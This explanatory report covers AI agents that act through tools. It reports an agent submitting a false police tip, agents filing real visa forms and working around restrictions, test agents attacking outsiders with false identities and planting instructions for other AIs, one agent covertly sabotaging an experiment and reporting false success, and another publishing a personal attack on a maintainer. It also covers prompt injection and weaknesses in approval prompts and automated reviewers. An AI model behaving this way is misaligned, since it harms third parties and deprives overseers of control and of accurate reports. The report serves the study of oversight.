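The model could send the tip because its browser could submit forms. With a browser that could only read pages, it could have written the same paragraph, but the text would have stayed in a test log. If the model had suggested the tip to a person, it would have reached the police only if she chose to report a sighting she knew she had never had.

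A spam filter limited the harm. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and said it had never reached homicide investigators. Officials didn't explain why. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that the tip entered police records normally, but the email announcing it went to spam. This looks more like luck than protection, since a spam filter can't check whether a witness exists. A tip with a plausible name and phone number might well have got through.

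Anthropic found the tip in its own records on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. Until then, the police hadn't known that a model sent it, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had little chance of finding out on their own, because it looked to them like any other anonymous tip. Anthropic could discover it only because it had kept its test records and searched them.

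### Visa forms and other workarounds

Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which its models had affected real websites. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

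This explanation doesn't fit the police tip well. The instructions allowed form submissions, so the model had no restriction to work around. It seems to have invented a task that suited the page and then carried it out.

Another case is better described as persistence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that AI agents in Anthropic's tests sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice versions of the site failed to load. If the agents had stopped when the practice versions failed, Anthropic would have lost only some test results.

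Again, the agents needed a browser that could submit forms. An AI that only advised would have explained how to fill in the application, or reported that the practice site was down. The harm was limited because the government hadn't processed any of the applications when the mistake was discovered. The public learned of the applications in October, so the one from May may have gone unnoticed for up to five months.

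The report also covers cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, obtained data that was meant to require payment or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact of all the cases was minimal. It has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

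Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic investigated itself and didn't disclose how many incidents it found or how many records it searched. The false tip could therefore be one run in a thousand or one in ten million. Anthropic began its review in July with cybersecurity tests, and only later extended it to tests in which Claude was supposed to have internet access. The 19 visa applications in August came after the review had started, and a review of old records can't stop an agent that is already submitting forms.

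### What is special about institutional channels

Tip forms, payment orders and code submissions are institutional channels, which organisations use to receive instructions or information and act on them. Organisations designed most of these channels for people, and several of the design choices work badly when an AI agent uses them.

Organisations generally assume that a person wrote each message they receive. When police read "I recall seeing someone", they can infer that the writer either saw something or is lying, and a person who lies to the police risks punishment. This reasoning fails for a language model, which saw nothing and does not face that risk. A chatbot's user would recognise the same sentence as generated text, but police who receive it through a form lack that context.

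Many channels also start a procedure without anyone deciding that the message warrants it. For example, a fraud claim can cancel a bank card. Software can spread the same way. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a test in which a model sent software to a public repository. The software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one that installs such packages automatically. If the model had only been able to advise, someone would have had to read its suggestion and publish the software.

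The sender is often hard to trace. The police learned only from Anthropic that a model had written the tip. A company with worse records might never have found out, and someone deliberately using an agent to mislead the police would have had no reason to confess.

Finally, most of these channels are free to use. Writing a false tip used to take a person at least a few minutes, which limited how many an office received. Agents remove most of that limit. In an invented example, a police department receives 50 genuine tips a day, and its filter blocks 95% of false tips but also 5% of genuine ones. If 20 false tips arrive each day, one gets through, along with about 47 genuine ones. If 1,000 arrive, 50 get through, and slightly more than half of what detectives read is false. The department could make the filter stricter, but would then lose more genuine tips.

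People can also flood an office with text from a chatbot, though somebody has to send each message. The closest real case in Anthropic's tests so far is the 19 visa applications in August, far too few to overwhelm the State Department.

### When a security test reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute disclosed a more serious case on August 4, 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access so they could download software, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to prevent hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions in total directed at real people and organisations.

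In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. It also sent deceptive messages to other people.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Five other models took none in the remaining 44 runs. These numbers don't give a reliable rate for any model, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

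The conditions were also unusual, because in some runs an error in the task description made the exercise seem impossible to solve by the intended route. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. As in Philadelphia, nobody had thought to prohibit the action. The institute hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it hadn't previously thought this necessary for models with safety training.

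The agents needed open internet access to do any of this. An advice-only system could have drafted the code and the messages, but a researcher would have had to create the false identities and contact the maintainer. Few researchers seem likely to do that to finish an exercise, so requiring a person to take those steps would probably have prevented almost all of these actions.

People outside the test limited the harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a sealed-off environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

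The agents acted between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, a general security alert about unusual data transfers led staff to the agents, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Detection was much faster than in Philadelphia, mostly because the institute was monitoring its network for other kinds of trouble. It still took up to three days because nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

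It is unclear whether the agents were treating their targets as real. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Similarly, models in DelegationBench were more cautious when judging an action than when carrying out a task, so a model's answer about whether an action is acceptable may not reliably predict what it will do with tools.

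In other incidents, the people running the test wrongly believed that the AI was confined to a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

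OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which its models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. An AI adviser that confused the two would have suggested attacking the wrong website, and a person would probably have checked before trying it.

One of Anthropic's four cases happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, had missed a set of tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

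The agents in these tests lacked some of the safeguards that ordinary users get, so the results may overstate the risk in everyday use. However, a milder case happened outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him online to pressure him into changing his mind. An advice-only system could only have drafted the attack, and its user would have had to post it. By the time the maintainer could find out about the attack, others could already read it.

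### Coaching a person to act

Researchers have also tested models in invented companies, where their actions can't affect real people. In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published the results of such simulations with models from six AI companies. In one scenario, a model that had been overruled asked a person for help.

In the scenario described by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Anthropic was about to release a new model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem with the company's leaders. A simulated version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looked at the evidence and rejected Claude's concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge an apparent cover-up and coached her on becoming a whistleblower.

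This is worrying because the model continued through somebody else after the people responsible for the decision had overruled it, and a model that had misread the test results could have done the same. Some people would still regard its actions as right, since employees who expose a cover-up often deserve praise.

Coaching requires no action tool, because the employee can write to a regulator herself. A regulator is also more likely to believe a named employee than an AI agent with an email account, so she may be more effective in that respect. An AI's access to a person can therefore partly replace direct access to an institution.

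Coaching an employee to act only partly replaces the model's ability to act through tools, because the employee can refuse, change the message or tell her manager what the model suggested. She also acts once, at human speed, while an agent could contact a hundred regulators in an afternoon. The simulation can't show how often a real employee would agree. The petition experiments suggest that coaching would work best on someone who already shared the model's concerns, because most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition.

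Other simulations gave models the means to act directly. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to an experiment that would alter an AI model. The project leader overruled it and restricted its posting in the team's discussion channel, but Gemini could still edit the files the experiment used.

In 19 of 20 runs, Gemini interfered without permission, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In the case the researchers describe in detail, it replaced a file so that the experiment appeared to work but changed nothing, then reported success. It admitted the substitution only when the project leader asked specific questions. If limited to advice, it could have kept objecting, but the experiment would have gone ahead as planned. Removing one channel had little effect because the agent still had a more powerful one.

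Eleven other models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, though many of them interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models on these results, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted this one while testing it on Gemini and one other model. Gemini also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

An advice-only system would have made less difference in another scenario, where the user was the wrongdoer. He was a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors a payment figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, drafted a reply that left out the $35,000, and removed that payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

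A chatbot could have drafted the same messages, and the founder would presumably have sent them, though he would have had to do more of the work. Leaving a person to decide whether to act on an AI's output offers little protection when that person wants the harmful result.

In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 used its tools against the dishonest founder instead of helping him. It sent information from his computer to the lawyer and, after he had told it to stop, warned the investors not to rely on the figure. An adviser could have told him that the figure was misleading, but could not have reached the lawyer or the investors without him.

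### Planted instructions

Sometimes an agent acts on a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in material an AI system reads to make the system follow their instructions instead of the user's. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stretch of text. Developers can train a model to treat the two differently, but the separation isn't perfect.

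Suppose the customer with the double charge asks an AI system for help, and someone has planted text on the shop's refund page to convince AI systems that duplicate charges can't be disputed. If the text misleads an adviser, it gives her a wrong answer. She may believe it and lose $84, or she may check with her bank. If the text misleads an agent that has her bank login, the agent might withdraw a dispute she has already filed.

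The difference is larger when the planted instruction is strange, because people are much better at catching absurd instructions than plausible ones. An adviser instructed to send her bank statement to an unknown address could only recommend that she do so, and she would almost certainly refuse. An agent with an email tool could send the statement before she saw anything, and no later correction would make it private again.

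Agents also tend to encounter more planted text than advisers because they read more. If one page in a thousand contained text that would mislead a particular model, an adviser that read two pages to answer a question would have about a 0.2% chance of encountering such text. An agent that read 200 pages during a long task would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Real pages aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, and nobody knows the true share, but longer tasks generally mean more exposure.

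Agents can plant malicious instructions as well as read them. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, one agent tried to leave some where it expected other AI systems to find them and carry them out. If those systems could only advise, a person would still have had to carry out the instructions.

A system's tools limit what planted text can do, even when the model follows it. If the customer's system can read her statement but can't send messages or change anything at the bank, a malicious page can corrupt its summary of the charges but can't move her money.

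## Does asking a person to approve each action keep that person in charge?

A common safeguard against such incidents is the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow one specific action before it runs. The prompt lets a user stop an agent, but it doesn't give her the knowledge to tell which actions to stop or the time to find out.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but the top executives may dominate the board, and may themselves rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose.

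In the model that Aghion and Tirole build, a boss can study the possible projects herself or rely on a subordinate. With probability E, she learns enough to choose the best project, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she accepts what the subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse on her own. The subordinate has a proposal with probability e, and on average it is worth a fraction α of B to her. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect to gain:

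E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose a programmer properly checks one in ten of an agent's requests, and the agent always has a request ready (E = 0.1 and e = 1). She has formal authority over every action, but the agent has real authority over the nine in ten she doesn't check. If its proposals are worth 95% as much to her as the best alternative, she still gets 95.5% of the possible gain. Checking everything would take ten times the effort and add only 4.5 percentage points, so approving without reading can be a sensible choice.

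However, a high average doesn't rule out a rare disaster. An agent whose proposals are worth 95% of the best alternative on most days can still propose an action that deletes a database. The model also implies that people have less control when they have more to oversee. A boss with too many responsibilities, or too little time before a decision, learns less about each project and approves more of them without review.

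### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of how closely people read approval prompts. In this coding study, 1,053 paid testers answered the prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

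The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer did equally well throughout. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

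People also added little to the automated reviewer, refusing only six commands that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A programmer who knows which database holds her customers' orders might notice a command that a stranger would approve. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Real mistakes are also often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. The true rate could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

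Anthropic was also defending a product change, since a week after publishing the results it made the automated reviewer the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The commands may have favored the reviewer, which Anthropic had designed to block destructive actions. This is more of a reason to doubt the 89% figure than the 13.6% figure.

Data from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose between the two, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

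### What people do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 97% of its approval prompts. Users who read every prompt carefully could still have a rate this high. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may pay more attention to a plan, or a plan may contain more to disagree with. A programmer often has her own view of how to build a feature, but few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

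Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see, some by granting standing permissions that allow a whole class of actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Some (5%) allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a short program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with rules that skip prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

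Programmers describe similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

People who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not noticeably more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Approving actions this way was more common among people who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who reported none (43%). Heavy users may both hear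 about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is reasonable. The survey also relies on self-reports from people who chose to take part, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions, many because respondents had answered suspiciously fast.

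Programmers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems and access to sensitive data without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and propose that approval prompts preview an action's effects in the same way. In the card dispute, the prompt would show the whole form. The survey did not test whether such previews would raise the 13.6%.

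### Ten harmful actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A person who reviews every action and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones would let about 8.6 through each day, while an automated reviewer that catches 89% would let about 1.1 through.

The figure of 1.1 is based on the assumption that the reviewer catches the agent's own mistakes as often as it caught the commands in the study. Those commands had nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. When an agent itself tries to delete the wrong database, something has usually led it to treat the action as correct, and the same thing may mislead the reviewer.

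Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a test on more realistic mistakes. The company collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. At that rate, 1.7 of the 10 harmful actions would get through. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since improved the reviewer.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the record of earlier versions. The reviewer allows this because it relates to the request. The agent presumably made the same mistake when it chose the action.

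Models can also share weaknesses from training, as their correlated wrong answers suggest. If these made the reviewer miss half of the harmful actions, five would go through each day, which is still fewer than 8.6.

A person may not catch the dangerous commands that an automated reviewer misses. The testers in the study refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). The missed commands may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

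### How overseeing wears people down

Asking people to concentrate harder may not solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities that good oversight requires.

A user who approves an agent's actions has to judge each step while trying to finish her own task. To do this, she must remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she relies on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is well written. She also gets less of the practice that taught her to recognise a bad step, because the agent does most of the work.

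Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a company treats approvals as a sign of good work, a tired user's approvals will reward whatever mistakes she missed. Over time, this could teach a model to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make its mistakes harder to spot.

Much of the argument comes from research on older machines. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses people who supervised automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including emergencies. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand loses the skill to do so. She needs that skill most when something has gone wrong, because the situation is unusual and she has to act quickly.

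Watching a machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened on it. Making operators keep a written log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

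The first operators of automated plants had learned to run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. Programmers who learned to code before agents existed are like those first operators. The computer science students who built a game with an agent already understood their own programs less well than those who used a chatbot.

The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for inattention. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it doesn't show whether people lose skills over months. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of chatbots and other automation as well as agents, and they present the effect on training as a risk without showing that it has occurred.

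People may also adapt to approving an agent's actions, as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to approve steps in a plan already under way. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't mean that people can't adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, practising the work without AI, and having people write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. Organisations could also plant known errors among the agent's requests, as Anthropic did in its study, and give a reviewer a rest when she misses them. This would measure attention directly, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance. Bainbridge also warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators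 would stop trusting it.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. They may be switching to a kind of control that suits them better. A programmer who lets an agent run and stops it when it goes wrong may have more control than one who approves 200 prompts without reading them.

The survey by Wu and colleagues partly supports this view, since 57% of the programmers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% cited the agent being about to run a risky or destructive command.

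Interrupting an agent works well for mistakes that develop over several minutes, such as building the wrong feature, but not for actions that take seconds, like the deletion of PocketOS's database. Programmers who gave their agents more freedom also did not report using more safeguards to compensate.

Supervising agents is still tiring when they don't constantly ask for approval. In the survey, 83% of the programmers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

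### Other ways to keep control

Approving every step is only one way to oversee an agent. The alternatives differ in what they catch, what they miss and what they cost:

| Method | Catches | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing plans instead of steps | Misunderstood goals and poor approaches | Steps that the plan leaves out or the agent changes | Effort before the work starts |
| Narrow tools and credentials | Any action outside the limits | Harmful uses of what remains allowed | Set-up work and a less useful agent |
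| A delay before an action takes effect | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Mistakes that nobody looks for | Slower work |
| Reversible actions first | Mistakes that appear before the final step | Mistakes that stay hidden until later | Test copies and backups |
| Automated review | Recognisable dangers, at any hour | Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the agent | Computing time and some blocked harmless actions |
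| Logs and alerts | Patterns across many actions | Harm done before anyone responds | Storage, privacy and time to investigate |

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers already put much of their effort into the plan, to reduce the supervision needed later. Some had several agents criticise the plan and used the disagreements to find gaps. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred an agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

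An agent can propose a good plan and then not follow it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts save time, but a plan may omit an important detail. For example, an agent can follow a sensible plan such as "Dispute the duplicate charge" and still allege fraud.

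Limits on an agent's tools and credentials don't depend on anyone's attention. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM. Eight restricted which tools their agents could use or how, and nine controlled access to data and tools. One made sure that an agent never used a confidential sales database together with Google Search, because that could have leaked the data.

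Such limits work only if software enforces them. Many of the IBM developers wrote rules into the agent's instructions, and eight worried that agents would break them. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent could get around even an enforced limit by emailing someone and persuading them to take the barred action. Giving an agent narrow credentials also requires keeping other keys, like the one the PocketOS agent found, out of its reach.

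Limiting an agent's tools makes it less useful. One developer told Lee and colleagues, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." For example, an agent whose only tool files disputes can't order the customer a new card.

If an action goes ahead after a delay unless the user cancels it, her absence counts as consent, whereas an approval prompt would block the action until she responded. A delay therefore helps only if somebody receives a clear notice and has a reason to read it. It suits actions that are easy to recognize from a notice, such as deleting a database or sending a large payment.

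Delaying every action would make an agent too slow to be useful. If each of twenty steps waited an hour, a short task would take most of a day. But if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's usage study estimated, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need to delay only about eight of them to cover the irreversible ones.

Shavit and colleagues also suggest a minimum review time, which stops people from approving instantly but can't make them read the request. Another suggestion is to have an agent stop periodically until a person reviews its work and lets it continue. This limits how long an agent can run unnoticed, though the agent could do a lot of damage between stops.

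An agent can do most of its work first in reversible ways, on copies, drafts and test systems, and leave the irreversible step until the end. In the card dispute, it can fetch the statement, compare the charges and save a draft before asking for approval. The customer then has to check only the final form, with the evidence in front of her, instead of approving several steps before she has seen any.

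One IBM developer designed an agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone", but Lee and colleagues found that not every action could be undone. Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

In Claude Code's automated review, a second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the pages so that instructions planted in them can't reach the reviewer. This makes it less likely that the same thing will mislead both models, but it also removes useful context. For example, if the user never named a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

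After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software sends actions to a person for approval instead of to the reviewer. It allows some low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing code within the project, without any review.

Outside tests give mixed evidence on how much protection the reviewer adds. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic reports that the reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after improvements. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to mislead Claude with planted text succeeded when the reviewer was on. But only 0.09% succeeded when it was off, so the underlying model provided nearly all the protection in that test.

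At IBM, 14 of the 35 developers checked agents' actions or results, often with another model. Seventeen worried that their controls were unreliable, and one said that adding an AI check means "introducing another point of failure". If the checker can only block actions, its failures can't directly cause a new harmful action, but they can give people false confidence. Anthropic advises against using its reviewer in place of careful human review where mistakes could damage important systems.

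A log lets people investigate an action they didn't stop, and an alert can show them a pattern that no single approval prompt would reveal. Without an alert, someone has to decide to check the log. An alert led the UK AI Security Institute to its agents within days, while the false murder tip sat in Anthropic's records for 72 days.

Only 20% of the programmers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions, compared with 63% who required approval or a warning before risky ones. This may be partly because reading logs is tedious. An agent's own summary is quicker to read but may leave out its failures, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking such summaries against the raw record. Detailed records also create a privacy risk, because they may contain everything the user showed the agent.

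### Fewer and better prompts

These methods can make approval more useful by leaving a person fewer decisions to make. Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages, and we can use each stage's error rates to work out what happens if the reviewer passes flagged actions to a person instead of blocking them.

The first stage is quick and cautious. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. If those rates applied to the agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a person would see about 93 requests a day, nine of them harmful. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about three hours. The second stage checks the flagged actions more carefully. With both stages, the person would see about 12 requests, eight of them harmful, and could review them in less than half an hour.

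With both stages, however, about 1.7 harmful actions a day would never reach her, compared with 0.7 after the first stage alone. She would still have to recognise the harmful requests she did see. People should find that easier when two in three requests are harmful than when one in a hundred is, because refusing would no longer be rare. But each session in the study with 1,053 testers included only one dangerous command, so the study didn't measure how much better people would do.

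## How does the law treat advice and action differently?

Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules with credit scores, medical software and websites in mind, and few of these rules depend on whether a system can act. Several depend on how strongly a system influences people's decisions, so an advice-only system can face stricter rules than an agent. When a person approves an agent's request without reading it, the law doesn't always treat her as having made the decision, even though she formally did.

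### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

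Despite the word "solely", the rule can cover a system that only advises. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court disagreed. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

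Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind the ruling. The first is that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The second is that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would have left a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the applicant would have had to ask the bank for it, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

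The SCHUFA test therefore depends largely on how often people follow the advice. By that standard, much of the advice studied by researchers would not count as a decision. In the sepsis experiment, for example, physicians chose the exact treatment recommended in only about a quarter of cases. But the court didn't say how often a company must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, so a lender that follows its scores 70% of the time can't be sure whether they count as decisions.

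Article 22 also covers only decisions about people. It doesn't apply when an agent deletes a company's database, even if no one supervised the agent, because the deletion isn't a decision about an individual.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and warned that human intervention could become a formality. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted this reframing. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text had apparently dropped it. A later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but would let a company automate a decision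 necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The Council agreed on its position on October 21, 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, final negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. Until the new law passes, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

### Influence under the EU AI Act

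The EU's AI Act defines AI systems broadly enough to include those that only make recommendations. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most of the Act's obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, and that a system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk. The category covers safety components of certain products and uses in eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Software that only recommends which job applicants to interview can therefore be high-risk, while a programming agent that can delete a live database may not be.

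General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have no single intended use. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if other materials suggest that people could use the system for those purposes.

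Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the eight areas if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision's outcome. To qualify, a system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or prepare material for an assessment. Software that sorts loan documents into folders would probably qualify. A credit scoring system like SCHUFA's could not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people by evaluating personal characteristics such as their reliability or financial situation.

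The exemption is hard to apply because a system's influence depends partly on its users. A provider must assess whether its system qualifies before selling it, when nobody yet knows how closely people will follow its output. Suppose a welfare office buys software to summarise applications, and its caseworkers read both the summary and the file. If they gradually stop opening the files, the summaries will start to determine who receives benefits, even though the software hasn't changed.

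These rules don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A European company that uses AI to screen job applicants today has to comply with the GDPR, but not yet with the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

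### Why a stop button may not be enough

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must make it possible for them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state". They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system, which the article mentions particularly for systems that give information or recommendations.

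Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that automatic shutdowns, stop buttons and reversal will work for agents. Developers can't specify every shutdown trigger in advance for an agent that works in unfamiliar situations. A person with a stop button has to understand what the agent is doing in time to press it. Reversal requires a known safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

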